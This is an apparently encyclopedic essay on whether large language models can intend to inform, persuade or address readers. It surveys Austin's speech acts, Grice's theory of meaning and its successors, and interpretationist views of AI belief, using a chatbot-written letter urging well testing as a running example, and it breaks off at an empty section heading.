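# Whether language models can intend to inform, persuade or address readers

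## The question, and the speech acts and language models it concerns

People usually write to others for a purpose, such as to inform, persuade, warn or greet them. Philosophers of language call this a communicative intention, meaning an intention to produce an effect in an audience partly by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce letters and advice that read as though someone wrote them with such an intention. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can have one, and they often use "intend", "inform" and "mean" in different senses.

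Suppose an official at a county health office asks a chatbot to write a letter persuading residents to have their wells tested. The chatbot's letter opens with "Dear neighbour", includes the sentences "Arsenic has no colour, smell or taste" and "A test takes ten minutes, and the county pays for it", and ends with a request to book before the end of June. The official skims the letter and posts it to four hundred households. One resident, who had assumed she would taste anything bad in her water, learns that she would not taste arsenic. Some residents book a test, one is frightened into drinking bottled water for a month, and many throw the letter away.

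By everyday standards the letter informed some people and persuaded some. The official wanted residents to test their wells, but the chatbot supplied the details about taste and the ten minutes. The official had not thought of mentioning them and may not have read the second paragraph. Did anything intend to tell residents about the taste of arsenic, or to persuade them by saying how short the test is? Or did the words just have those effects, much as the sight of a dark cloud leads people to expect rain and go indoors?

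### Saying, doing in saying, and bringing about by saying

The usual terms for analysing such a case come from the philosopher J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). A locutionary act is the act of saying something, using words with a certain sense and reference. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying it, such as informing, ordering or warning. A perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as convincing or deterring. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" to another man. In saying it he urges the other man to shoot, and if the other man goes along, he has persuaded him.

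As a locution, the sentence about arsenic states that the element lacks three properties. In writing it to the residents, a human writer would be informing them and, given the rest of the page, probably warning them too. By writing it, the writer might convince a resident, alarm her or get her to phone.

The words alone do not fix the illocutionary act. Someone who shouts "It is going to charge" about a bull may be warning others or just making a remark, and Austin points out that we can know exactly what the sentence means and still not know which. He also gives a rough test for distinguishing illocutionary from perlocutionary acts. Saying "I warn you that the water may be unsafe" can itself be a warning, but saying "I convince you that the water may be unsafe" does not convince anyone. We can also establish that someone argued for a claim without asking whether any listener was persuaded.

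Perlocutionary effects need not be intended. A person may put a friend off a plan by mentioning, "guilelessly yet opportunely" as Austin puts it, what the plan would lead to. The resident's month of bottled water is a perlocutionary effect of the letter, and so are the bookings, but neither is evidence on its own that anything intended it. We would have to show a perlocutionary intention, which is an intention to bring about such an effect, whether or not the reader recognises that intention.

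On Austin's account, an illocutionary act requires uptake, the reader's recognition of which act the writer is performing. A speaker has not warned an audience, for example, unless it hears the words and takes them in the right way. The residents were ready to give uptake, since they took the letter as information and as urging. But Austin also denies that an illocutionary act simply consists in achieving this effect, so the residents' reaction cannot settle whether anyone informed them.

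Performing a speech act takes more than saying the words. Ball observes in *Speech Acts, Actions, and Events* that an actor on stage can say "I promise", with the words' ordinary meaning, and promise nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a sleeper who mumbles a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower and is not bound by it. Ball leaves open whether the missing ingredient is a rule, an intention or both, and much of the dispute over language models depends on the answer. Austin leaned towards rules, holding that an illocutionary act is done as conforming to a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a speech act as one that a person can perform by meaning that they are performing it, which makes the speaker's mind part of the definition. If convention is enough, a chatbot's letter on county notepaper might inform residents whatever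 went on inside the chatbot, but if the act also requires an intention, there must be someone who has that intention.

A sceptic can also deny that a language model performs even a locutionary act. Austin says that a monkey whose noise is indistinguishable from "go" has not uttered the word. A person who reads out a Latin sentence without understanding it has uttered words, but has not used them with a sense and a reference. On a severe view, a chatbot that produces the well letter does the same.

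### What the sentence means and what the writer means

"Meaning" is similarly ambiguous. Sentence meaning is what the words mean by the conventions of the language, and speaker meaning is what someone means by an utterance on a particular occasion. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Alice asks Bill whether he wants to go to the cinema, and Bill answers "I have to work". His sentence means only that he has to work, but he also means "no". A speaker can even mean something without using a sentence, as when a woman answers a question about how she feels by pulling a bottle of aspirin out of her bag.

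The well letter raises the opposite possibility, that a sentence has no speaker meaning behind it. Any resident who reads English can understand "A test takes ten minutes, and the county pays for it" without knowing where the letter came from. She will probably also gather that she has no good excuse for putting the test off. The sentence doesn't state this, and she infers it by assuming that someone put the sentence there for a reason. If nobody did, she has inferred a message that nobody sent. The philosopher Paul Grice explained speaker meaning through the speaker's intentions, and the term "communicative intention" comes from the literature that followed him.

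Informing, persuading and addressing differ in what they aim at. Someone who informs wants the reader to come to know or believe something. Someone who persuades wants the reader to change her mind or her conduct, and chooses considerations likely to bring that about. The two often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A resident may understand and believe the facts in the letter but never book, or she may skip the facts and book because the letter seemed friendly. Austin lists informing among the illocutionary acts and persuading among the perlocutionary ones. The illocutionary act that corresponds to persuading is urging, which a writer can do without persuading anyone.

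To address someone is to intend that they take the words as meant for them. "Dear neighbour" reports no fact and recommends nothing. It succeeds when the reader recognises that the writer means her, even if only as "whoever has a well around here". Addressing has less content than informing or persuading, but it may not require less of the writer, since it is hard to see how anyone could address a reader without having some reader in mind. A system might therefore meet the requirements for one of these acts but not another.

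### What a language model is, and which one wrote the letter

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical weights. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and during training it learns to estimate

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

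the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. An algorithm compares the estimates with the token that really came next, nudges the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words.

To produce a letter, the software takes one token from the estimated distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It usually draws the token partly at random, which engineers call sampling. The official could therefore send the same request twice and get two different letters, perhaps one that mentions the ten minutes and one that doesn't.

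Training on prediction alone yields a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given the official's request, a base model might well continue with a second request, as if the page were a list of writing exercises. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further, or fine-tune it, first on selected examples of requests with good responses. They then collect people's rankings of alternative responses, usually based on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and adjust the model towards the kind people prefer. Human readers' reactions thus help shape the weights that later produce the well letter, although those readers may never have owned a well.

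The company or office that offers the chatbot normally adds a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's request and that the user usually does not see. It might specify that the chatbot serves county staff and should keep letters under a page. Fine-tuning and the system prompt together produce the assistant character, the consistent speaker with a name and manner that the chatbot presents to users. The official who thinks "it wrote me a nice letter" probably has this character in mind, rather than the model's weights, which could just as readily produce a pirate's monologue.

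Developers also build agents, in which a language model works over many steps with tools such as databases, search engines and email. An agent asked to get two hundred wells tested by July could look up the households, send the letter, check the bookings, and send a letter with different arguments to those who had not replied. Many recent models also produce a "reasoning trace" before their answer, so something like a plan for the letter may be written before the letter itself. But it would be rash to treat the trace as a record of what the system was doing. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and validity of such traces can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct.

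A claim that is true of a base model may therefore be false of the assistant or agent built on it. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because developers pretrain these models to predict tokens, the models only predict tokens and cannot have any more sophisticated capacity. This inference leaves out later fine-tuning, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. They cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factually accurate output, which training to predict text does not obviously do. These points do not show that the assistant has intentions, but they do mean that a description of pretraining is not enough to rule them out.

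### How the dispute began

The present argument dates from a time when nearly all language models were base models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define linguistic meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to evoke, such as conveying information, asking for something or socialising. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits their intent, and the listener infers the intent from that meaning, the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. A model trained only on text has access to the expressions but not the intents, so, they argue, it cannot learn meaning.

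Bender and Koller's illustration is an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two stranded islanders, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", and she accepts this because she supplies all the meaning herself. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Yet Bender and Koller give the octopus intentions. It is lonely and passes itself off as someone else, but doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. The story therefore makes a better case that something can string words together without understanding them than that whatever does so has no intentions toward its reader.

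Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversational test. Millière and Buckner report that leading models now reliably pass short controlled tests. This does not refute the prediction, because the tests are short and because Bender and Koller explicitly define a "language model" as a system trained only to predict strings. That definition also means their argument does not automatically apply to the chatbot that produced the well letter.

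The denial became famous a year later, when Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in "any model of the reader's state of mind". Readers find the text coherent, they argued, because people habitually look for someone's beliefs and intentions behind any text in their own language. Their reasons for denying intent were that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine has no ability to do so. The first reason fits the models of 2021 better than assistants whose developers fine-tune them on readers' rankings, and the second nearly restates the conclusion. Bender answered the objection that people also repeat what they have heard in an interview for WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*.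 She said that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them, and do so with communicative intent.

In a footnote Bender, Gebru and colleagues consider systems that steer a model towards a chosen topic or style, and deny that this amounts to communicative intent either. One way to tell the difference, they suggest, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what comes out. That is a question about responsibility, and quite unlike the question whether a network represents its reader. Their denial runs several such matters together, and each could turn out differently for the well letter:

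1. Is there an aim, something in the system that works towards an effect on the residents?
2. Is there a settled message, fixed before the words that express it?
3. Is there a represented reader, some internal stand-in for what residents know, doubt or want?
4. Is there a wish to be understood, an aim that residents recognise the attempt to tell or urge them?
5. Is there a bearer, be it the model, the assistant character, the official or the company, whose intention it is?

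## What a communicative intention consists of

The fourth question on that list may look odd. If the county wants wells tested, why should it matter whether residents notice that the letter is meant to get them to do it? Paul Grice gave the classic answer, and most later definitions of a communicative intention are corrected versions of his.

Grice (1957) begins *Meaning* by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". Spots can mean measles, but only if the patient has measles, and nobody means anything by the spots. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken, and somebody meant something by them, or at least should have. Grice wanted to explain the second use.

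Grice argues that a regular link between a signal and a belief does not explain this kind of meaning. People tend to put on a tail coat when they think they are going to a dance, and onlookers tend to conclude that they are, yet putting on the coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" as the rings on a bus's bell mean "the bus is full". Likewise, even if a chatbot wrote about arsenic only when something inside it tracked the facts, and residents reliably believed what they read, that alone would not amount to meaning in Grice's sense.

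### Grice's three clauses

Grice looks instead at what the person intends. On his account a writer means something by a text when the writer produces it intending:

1. that the text have some effect on an audience, such as a belief;
2. that the audience recognise that the writer intends this effect;
3. that this recognition be part of the audience's reason for responding as intended.

The first clause is too weak on its own. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to believe that its owner is the murderer, but doesn't tell the detective anything. The plan depends on the detective not knowing about it.

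The second clause rules out the handkerchief case but not Herod's. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and he is open about intending it. But the head alone is enough to convince her, whether or not she recognizes his intention. Grice says the same of a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is. He wants to distinguish telling people something from "deliberately and openly letting someone know".

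Grice compares two ways of informing Mr X that another man has been too familiar with Mrs X. If Grice shows Mr X a photograph of the pair, Mr X will suspect his wife, just as he would have if he had found the photograph by accident. If Grice draws the scene, the drawing gives Mr X no reason to believe anything unless he takes Grice to be informing him rather than doodling. Grice counts the drawing as a case of meaning and the photograph as something less, because only the drawing satisfies the third clause.

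"Arsenic has no colour, smell or taste" works like the drawing. The resident cannot check it by sipping her water, and her reason to believe it is that she assumes someone who knows is telling her. If she learns that it was written by a chatbot that is usually right about chemistry, she may still believe it, as she would believe a thermometer. But then no one's intention is among her reasons, and the sentence affects her much as the photograph affects Mr X.

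The clauses also cover requests and orders, where the intended effect is an action. Someone who wants a greedy visitor to leave could throw a pound note out of the window or point to the door. Only the pointing means anything, because only the pointing is intended to make him leave partly by showing him that he is being asked to. Grice adds that the recognition must give the audience a reason to respond and not merely trigger the response. He imagines a person who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt expresses a wish that he should blush. The grunt satisfies the clauses if we read "reason" loosely, but Grice denies that it means anything, because the man can't control his blushing. The resident booked a test because the letter seemed friendly. If the friendliness gave her no reason to book and simply put her in the mood, then on this account nobody meant "book a test" by it,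 even if somebody chose the tone to get her to book.

Grice denies that his account fills our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", so someone who says "mind the step" need not do a good deal of thinking. An explicit plan is strong evidence of what a speaker intends, but it isn't conclusive, because a speaker may announce an unusual use of a word and then slip back into the usual one. Grice also admits that traffic lights are an awkward case. A red light means that the traffic is to stop, yet it would be unnatural to say that the town corporation meant this by that particular change of the light. He says only that there seems to be "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". A letter that a machine composed and an official posted unread is awkward in a similar way.

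### Hidden aims and the threat of a regress

Grice had tried to exclude concealment, but Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, describes a form of it that satisfies all three clauses. Strawson's case is abstract, but an example would be a county inspector who wants a resident to believe that her well is contaminated. He smears the casing with a paste that looks like a chemical deposit, knowing that she is watching from behind a curtain and thinks he has not noticed her. She sees that the deposit is fake. She also concludes that he wants her to believe the well is contaminated and would not want this unless it were true, so she believes it.

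The inspector planned all of this, including that she would recognise his aim and take it as a reason. Yet he has not told her that the well is contaminated, or even tried to. She thinks she has caught him secretly arranging something. Strawson therefore adds a fourth clause, which requires the speaker also to intend that the audience recognise the intention in the second clause, namely the intention that the audience recognise the speaker's aim.

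But a more devious inspector could repeat the trick one level up. He could openly want her to see that he wants his aim recognised, while hiding some further part of the plan. Ruling that out would take a fifth clause, and so on. Strawson saw this possible regress and called it "logically embarrassing", though he did not think an endless series was necessarily objectionable.

Stephen Schiffer's book *Meaning* (1972) pursued the regress and proposed to replace the growing list with a single condition, that the relevant facts be mutual knowledge. If $K_W$ stands for "the writer knows that" and $K_R$ for "the reader knows that", a fact $p$ is mutual knowledge between them when

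$$K_W\,p,\quad K_R\,p,\quad K_W K_R\,p,\quad K_R K_W\,p,\quad K_W K_R K_W\,p,\ \dots$$

and so on without end. Schiffer's example is two people at dinner with a candle on the table between them. Each can see the candle and can see that the other is facing it. From this either could work out any line in the series, although neither will bother to think past the first few. An endless list of things that people are in a position to know does not require an endless list of thoughts.

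Schiffer (2017), in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning*, restates the resulting definition. A speaker means that $p$ if they intend it to be mutual knowledge with some audience that the utterance has a certain feature and, on that basis, that they produced it intending the audience actively to believe $p$. The most important feature is normally the sentence's meaning. The inspector does not meet this definition because he hides from the resident that he knows she is watching. Schiffer uses "mutual knowledge" as a placeholder for whatever the right account of openness is. David Lewis had independently developed a similar notion, common knowledge. Warner (2025), in *Gricean Theories of Reference*, still adds a common-knowledge condition to Grice's three clauses.

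Grice preferred a prohibition to Schiffer's requirement that the writer aim at a shared, open situation. In *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969), he proposed that the speaker must not intend the audience to rely on some step of reasoning while also intending the audience to think that the speaker intends otherwise. This rules out only a certain kind of deceit, so a system that makes no plans about what readers think of its plans would comply automatically, though it would still have to meet the original three clauses.

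Schiffer no longer thinks that this programme can succeed. In his example, Tom tells a woman looking for her son, "A boy was here a little while ago". Tom plainly means something, but it is vague how long "a little while" is and how large an area "here" covers. According to Schiffer, no account of the proposition Tom meant can adequately explain this vagueness, so a definition that makes meaning a relation to one proposition fails. He thinks rival theories face the same problem. Whether or not his argument succeeds, the example is a reason not to require a perfectly exact message from a chatbot, since Tom doesn't have one either.

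### Belief, understanding and the single reflexive intention

The effect in the first clause has caused as much trouble as the recognition. For statements, Grice took the effect to be a belief, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects cases that do not fit. A speaker who reminds someone that a woman's name is Rose isn't trying to produce the belief, since the hearer already has it. Schiffer handles this case with the phrase "actively to believe", which requires only that the belief come to mind. It is harder to accommodate a student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815, or a station employee who reads out the departures because it is her job and does not care whether any passenger believes her. Both seem to mean what they say without intending to produce a belief.

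John Searle raised a different objection to Grice's account in *What Is a Speech Act?* (1965). In his example, an American soldier captured by Italian troops wants them to think that he is a German officer. He recites the only German he remembers, a line of poetry asking whether the listener knows the land where the lemon trees bloom. He intends them to form the belief by recognising that he wants them to. On Grice's account he seems to mean "I am a German officer", but Searle finds it absurd that a question about lemon trees could mean that. In the passage that The Open University reprints, he concludes that an analysis of meaning must capture both the speaker's intention and the conventions governing the words, and especially how they are related.

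Four years later, in *Speech Acts*, Searle argued that the effect a speaker essentially intends is for the hearer to understand. Someone who says "Hello" wants the hearer to recognise, from knowing the rules for that word, that she is being greeted, but need not want her to believe or do anything further. On this account, the student and the station employee no longer pose a problem. Griceans reply that Searle's definition risks being circular, since to understand a speaker is to grasp what the speaker means. This objection is stronger if the goal is to explain meaning in terms that do not presuppose it than if the goal is to say what a letter-writer has to intend.

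Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, also treat understanding as the goal, and combine the clauses into one reflexive intention. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise this very intention, and that recognition alone fulfils it. Most intentions, such as my intention to open a jar, are not fulfilled just because someone recognises them. But if I intend you to see that I am apologising, I succeed once you see it, even if you stay angry.

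On their view, the hearer has to recognise the attitude that the speaker expresses, such as a belief, a desire or regret. Someone who says "I'm going to pay you back for that" may be making a promise or a threat, and the hearer cannot tell which from the words alone. She works it out from the content, the context, and the assumption that the speaker intends her to be able to do so. To express an attitude in this sense is to intend the hearer to take one's words as a reason to think one has it. A liar can do that, so the account does not require the writer of the well letter to believe what the letter states, only to intend residents to take the writer as believing it.

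Bach and Harnish present this as an analysis of what communication requires, and they acknowledge that people's actual psychology may not match it. They write that they could insist that if people do not really have such intentions, then people do not communicate when they talk. "Then the question would arise, What do they do?" They try to show that people plausibly do have these intentions, while conceding that they cannot demonstrate it. The case for ordinary speakers therefore also rests partly on plausibility, which is relevant when applying this standard to a chatbot. Whether the reflexive part is too demanding for young children or language models is a separate dispute.

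Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson give a different analysis in *Relevance* (1986). On their account, a speaker has an informative intention, to make something manifest to an audience, and a second intention, to make the informative intention manifest to both speaker and audience. Something is manifest to a person if she can notice it and accept it as true or probably true, even if she doesn't believe it. Sperber and Wilson use "communicative intention" only for the second, whereas the term usually also covers the intention to produce an effect in the audience.

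One of their examples shows that someone can have an informative intention without the upper layer. Mary wants Peter to mend her broken hair-drier but doesn't want to ask, so she takes it to pieces and leaves the pieces lying around as if she were mending it herself. She hopes Peter will see what she is up to, but she keeps her purpose from being openly acknowledged between them. If he takes the hint, she can still truthfully say that she never asked.

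### Being understood and getting results

With these revisions, we can say exactly how informing and persuading differ. Strawson points out that a hearer who understands an utterance correctly has fulfilled the speaker's wish for recognition, but not necessarily the wish that prompted the utterance. The resident may understand that the letter is telling her about arsenic and not believe it, but its writer, if it had one, has still told her. An illocutionary intention succeeds with uptake, while a perlocutionary intention succeeds only if the further effect occurs. If she never books, nobody has persuaded her to, even if she clearly understood that somebody was urging her to.

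In everyday speech, "inform" can require only that the reader understands, or also that she believes what she is told. We hesitate to say that a letter informed a resident who did not believe it, though we would happily say that it told her. When informing requires belief, it needs an effect beyond uptake, just as persuading does. It still differs from persuading because the writer normally aims to produce the belief openly, by being recognised as telling her.

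Grice had already distinguished what a speaker means from what the speaker hopes will follow. Suppose a writer tells residents that the test is free in order to get them to book. The writer expects the belief that it is free to lead them to book, even if they don't recognise that the writer wants them to. Booking is therefore not part of what the writer means by the sentence. Strawson adds that a speaker sometimes openly aims at more than belief. Someone who warns a skater that the ice is thin wants the skater to believe it and to be on guard, and wants the skater to recognise both wishes. On the second page of the well letter, the writer asks residents to book before the end of June. This makes booking an open aim too, so the writer is urging residents to act as well as informing them.

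Other aims fail if the audience recognises them. People who show off speak in order to be admired, but an audience that notices this is likely to feel disgust instead. People who insinuate want the audience to suspect what they are doing, but not to be sure of it. Strawson excludes showing off from the illocutionary acts because the speaker does not intend to impress by getting the audience to recognise that aim, and he excludes insinuating because the speaker cannot openly avow the intention. Yet in both cases the speaker is clearly trying to affect somebody's mind, often skilfully.

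Covert influence on readers has the same structure. A copywriter might choose "Dear neighbour" after finding that the phrase makes people feel slightly guilty about ignoring a letter. The copywriter intends the phrase to bring in more bookings, which is a perlocutionary intention, but would rather residents didn't notice the device, since a resident who did might well throw the letter away. So there is no communicative intention behind that choice of words, even though the same writer may have one in stating that the test is free. The sentence about the ten minutes is different, because a resident can see exactly why it is there and still find it a good reason to book.

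Evidence that a system steers readers towards some belief or action would therefore support, at most, a perlocutionary intention. Showing that the system wants readers to recognise what it is doing would require separate evidence.

A speech act can also take effect without a suitable intention. Strawson's example is a bridge player who lets slip the word "redouble". If the play is strict, he has redoubled without meaning to, because the rules make the word count whatever he intended. Strawson regards this as a deviant case. Verdicts and marriages likewise depend on a recognised procedure, and Strawson doubts that we can even identify a single audience whose response the speaker wants. But he denies that all speech acts work this way. "The ice over there is very thin" can be a warning without any convention beyond those that give the words their meaning, so we have to look to the speaker's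 intention to tell whether it is one.

### Writing for readers who are not there

Nearly all of these examples involve two people in the same room, or at least within sight of each other. The official has met few of the four hundred residents and will not see their faces as they read, so the official cannot notice a puzzled look and try again. Writer and reader also have no object in view together, like the candle on the table. Whatever is open between them has to come from the envelope, the county notepaper and the shared practice of sending letters.

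Grice discussed such cases in his 1969 paper, including notices put up for whoever comes along, diary entries, and people rehearsing their half of a conversation. He proposed that it is enough for the writer to intend that anyone with a certain feature would, on reading the text, recognise the intention and respond accordingly. The writer need not intend an effect on anyone in particular. The feature might be having a well in this county, for the well letter, or being the writer ten years later, for a private diary.

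This usefully lowers the requirement, because the writer of a form letter must have a kind of reader in mind but need not know any of the individuals. So the fact that a chatbot has never met the residents counts against it no more than it would against a new clerk in the health office. The conditional form is less convincing for someone who writes a page in a rage and burns it. Perhaps a suitable reader would have understood the page, but it is hard to believe that the writer had to intend this in order to mean anything.

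Billboards raise a related difficulty about whom a text addresses. In *Billboards, Bombs and Shotgun Weddings* (2009), Andy Egan discusses a roadside sign that reads "Jesus loves you". One driver reads that Jesus loves him, and the next reads that Jesus loves her. Egan argues from this case that what a sentence conveys can depend on the recipient's situation as well as the situation it came from. The people who paid for the sign had no thoughts about either driver. If they nevertheless addressed both, then a writer can address someone without thinking about that person in particular, by intending to address whoever passes a sign or opens a letter that begins "Dear neighbour".

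Walter Ong, a scholar of literature and oral culture, argued in *The Writer's Audience Is Always a Fiction* (1975) that a writer has to imagine readers in some role, and that readers have to learn to play it. Ernest Hemingway opens *A Farewell to Arms* by mentioning "that year" and "the river" without explanation, which casts the reader as a companion who already knows which year and river he means. Ong also describes a pupil who has to write about his summer holidays but doesn't know whom to write for. The pupil solves this by remembering how the narrator of *Tom Sawyer* addresses readers and writing for the same people.

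Ong was writing about people, but a language model trained on a great many letters can also get its reader from other texts, as his pupil does. This could explain how a chatbot writes for a plausible neighbour without ever having had one, but it would not show that the chatbot intends anything towards that neighbour. The pupil borrows a reader because he wants to tell somebody about his holidays, and it is disputed whether anything comparable is true of the chatbot.

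Strawson reports an objection by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that a person can make a bequest even if no one ever reads the will. Strawson concludes that aiming at uptake, the audience's understanding of the act, is a standard but not invariable element of an illocutionary act. On Austin's view of uptake, the residents who threw their letters away unread were not warned, but this doesn't affect whether the sender intended to warn them.

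### Accounts that ask for less

Some philosophers have removed the audience from the definition of meaning something, so that it covers writing intended for no reader, such as an angry diary entry or a page the writer burns. Wayne Davis, in *Meaning, Expression, and Thought* (2003), holds that to mean something is to express a thought or other mental state, which people do by using words as an indication of it. Mitchell Green, in *Self-Expression* (2007), keeps the openness that Grice and Strawson cared about, but argues that a person can openly show what she thinks without intending to affect anyone.

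Accounts that define meaning as the expression of thought, such as Davis's, depend less on the reader and more on the writer. Something can express a thought only if it has thoughts, so a sceptic who doubts that there is any thinking behind a chatbot's text will doubt that the chatbot meets Davis's conditions as well as Grice's. Bach and Harnish also speak of "expressing" an attitude, but they define it by what the speaker intends a hearer to conclude, so their account still depends on an intention toward an audience.

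Richard Moore keeps the requirement of an audience but simplifies what the speaker must think about it. In *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development* (2017), he describes minimally Gricean acts, which require neither a concept of belief nor several layers of thoughts about thoughts. The communicator produces a sign to get a response and does something to address it to the other party, as when a child catches an adult's eye before pointing to a cup. Catching her eye shows the adult that the sign is for her and that the child wants something from her. In Moore's view, this is enough to give the act the structure Grice described. Moore's cases are face to face, and it isn't obvious what would serve the purpose of eye contact in a letter. "Dear neighbour" might, if whatever wrote it used the phrase to get the reader's attention and not merely because letters usually start that way.

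Another less demanding account defines speaker meaning by what the speaker commits to, rather than by an intended effect. Frank Vlach takes this approach in *Speaker's meaning*, and concedes that commitment is itself undefined and "something of a challenge". The approach leads towards norm-based accounts of assertion.

The table below shows what the intention-based and expression-based accounts require in the case of the letter's sentence about arsenic. The last row gives a bare perlocutionary intention for comparison.

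| Account | What whatever wrote the letter would need | What it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Grice | An aim that residents believe the sentence, that they recognise this aim, and that recognising it give them a reason to believe | A conscious plan |
| Strawson | All of that, and an aim that residents recognise that it wants its aim recognised | Success in getting residents to believe |
| Schiffer's 1972 definition | An aim that it be mutual knowledge what the letter is trying to get residents to believe | Separate thoughts for every level of the series |
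| Searle (1969) | An aim that residents recognise, from the rules of English, that the letter is telling them about arsenic | Any wish that they believe it |
| Bach and Harnish | One reflexive intention, that residents take the letter as expressing a belief about arsenic | Sincerity, or agreement from the residents |
| Sperber and Wilson | An aim to make the fact about arsenic manifest, and an aim to make that aim openly manifest | Certainty that residents will accept it |
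| Davis and Green | A thought about arsenic, and the deliberate use of words to show it | Any intended effect on a reader |
| Moore | An aim at a response from residents, and an act that addresses the sentence to them | A concept of belief |
| Perlocutionary intention alone | An aim that residents end up with the belief, or book a test | Any wish that residents recognise the aim |

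## When a system counts as having intentions

Every account in the table requires the writer to have an aim or a thought, or to act deliberately, but none explains what it takes to do so. We can usually do without that explanation for human writers, but whether a chatbot meets the requirement depends largely on it. Philosophers have proposed different tests. Interpretationists ask whether we can predict a system's behaviour well enough by attributing intentions to it. Representationalists look for internal states with the right content and causal role. On Michael Bratman's planning theory, an intention must commit the agent and so limit what it later considers.

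### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, distinguished three stances from which we can predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. From the intentional stance, we credit it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs, its senses and its past, and expect it to act rationally on them. For example, we predict that a thirsty deer that can see a pond will probably walk towards it, unless it believes a wolf is there.

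On Dennett's view, a system really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions that we could not feasibly get from the other two stances. These beliefs and desires need not be conscious, and no particular part of the system has to correspond to each of them. Dennett adds that we should take up the intentional stance only where it predicts more than the other stances can, and attribute no richer beliefs and desires than the predictions require. We may treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something at a set level, but it cannot tell a room from a fish tank, so we should not credit it with beliefs about rooms.

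Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, argued that a system can be in error only if it is mostly right, a point Cappelen and Dever (2025) recall in *Going Whole Hog*. On his view, we cannot attribute one mistaken belief to a system without also attributing many true ones. A chatbot's occasional fabrications therefore would not show that it lacks beliefs, although general incoherence might.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies Dennett's version to chatbots, partly because it requires nothing specific of a system's internal workings and so gives language models the best chance of passing. He questioned ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that the bride was in Berdychiv too. Frankish then supposed that Balzac was Sally's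 favourite author and that Sally wanted to visit the town where her favourite author had married. The chatbot gave Berdychiv as her destination.

Frankish doubts that anyone could have predicted these replies without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Nobody can trace the physics of a network with billions of parameters, and from the design stance we can predict only that the replies will be suitable. We could predict that much of a model that spoke a language we didn't know, without knowing what it would say. Predictions based on attributed beliefs can fail, since on another trial the model put the wedding in Paris, but Frankish concludes that by this standard language models have a great many beliefs.

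Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires. Under the intentional stance, we attribute the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and he sees no need that a language model could meet by informing, warning or comforting anyone. People want to do these things because they are social animals who cannot live without cooperation. But if the model wants nothing, the intentional stance cannot explain why it produces any sentence at all.

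Frankish's solution is to attribute to the model a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that counts as cooperative by human standards, that is, suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for verse. On this view, a language model performs only one type of intentional action, making a move in the game. It doesn't assert, advise or warn, and it performs no perlocutionary acts, such as alarming or convincing somebody, though its words may well have those effects. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and only one goal.

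Frankish's argument from needs is weaker than it looks. A chess program has no needs either, but he still credits it with a desire to play chess, because that is the least we have to attribute to it to predict its moves. By the same reasoning, a language model could have a desire to inform if we had to attribute one to predict what it does. His argument therefore has to rest on parsimony, which gives it good support in the case of the well letter. The official asked for a persuasive letter, and a player of the chat game who knows what persuades people will produce one. We can't predict anything further by adding that the chatbot wants residents to book, because it does nothing more about the wells once the letter is finished.

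But Frankish also considers the objection that people might only be playing the chat game too. He replies that a person's talk belongs to a large web of other behaviour, and that we need a wider range of desires to make sense of it all. An agent that checks the bookings and writes again to residents who did not respond has at least a small web of this kind. If we suppose that it is trying to get two hundred wells tested, we can predict that it will stop at two hundred and try the telephone if the post fails. We could predict neither if we supposed only that it wants to chat. Frankish could enlarge the game to include bookings, but then the desire to play it would include a desire that residents book, which comes close to a perlocutionary intention.

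### New names for new things

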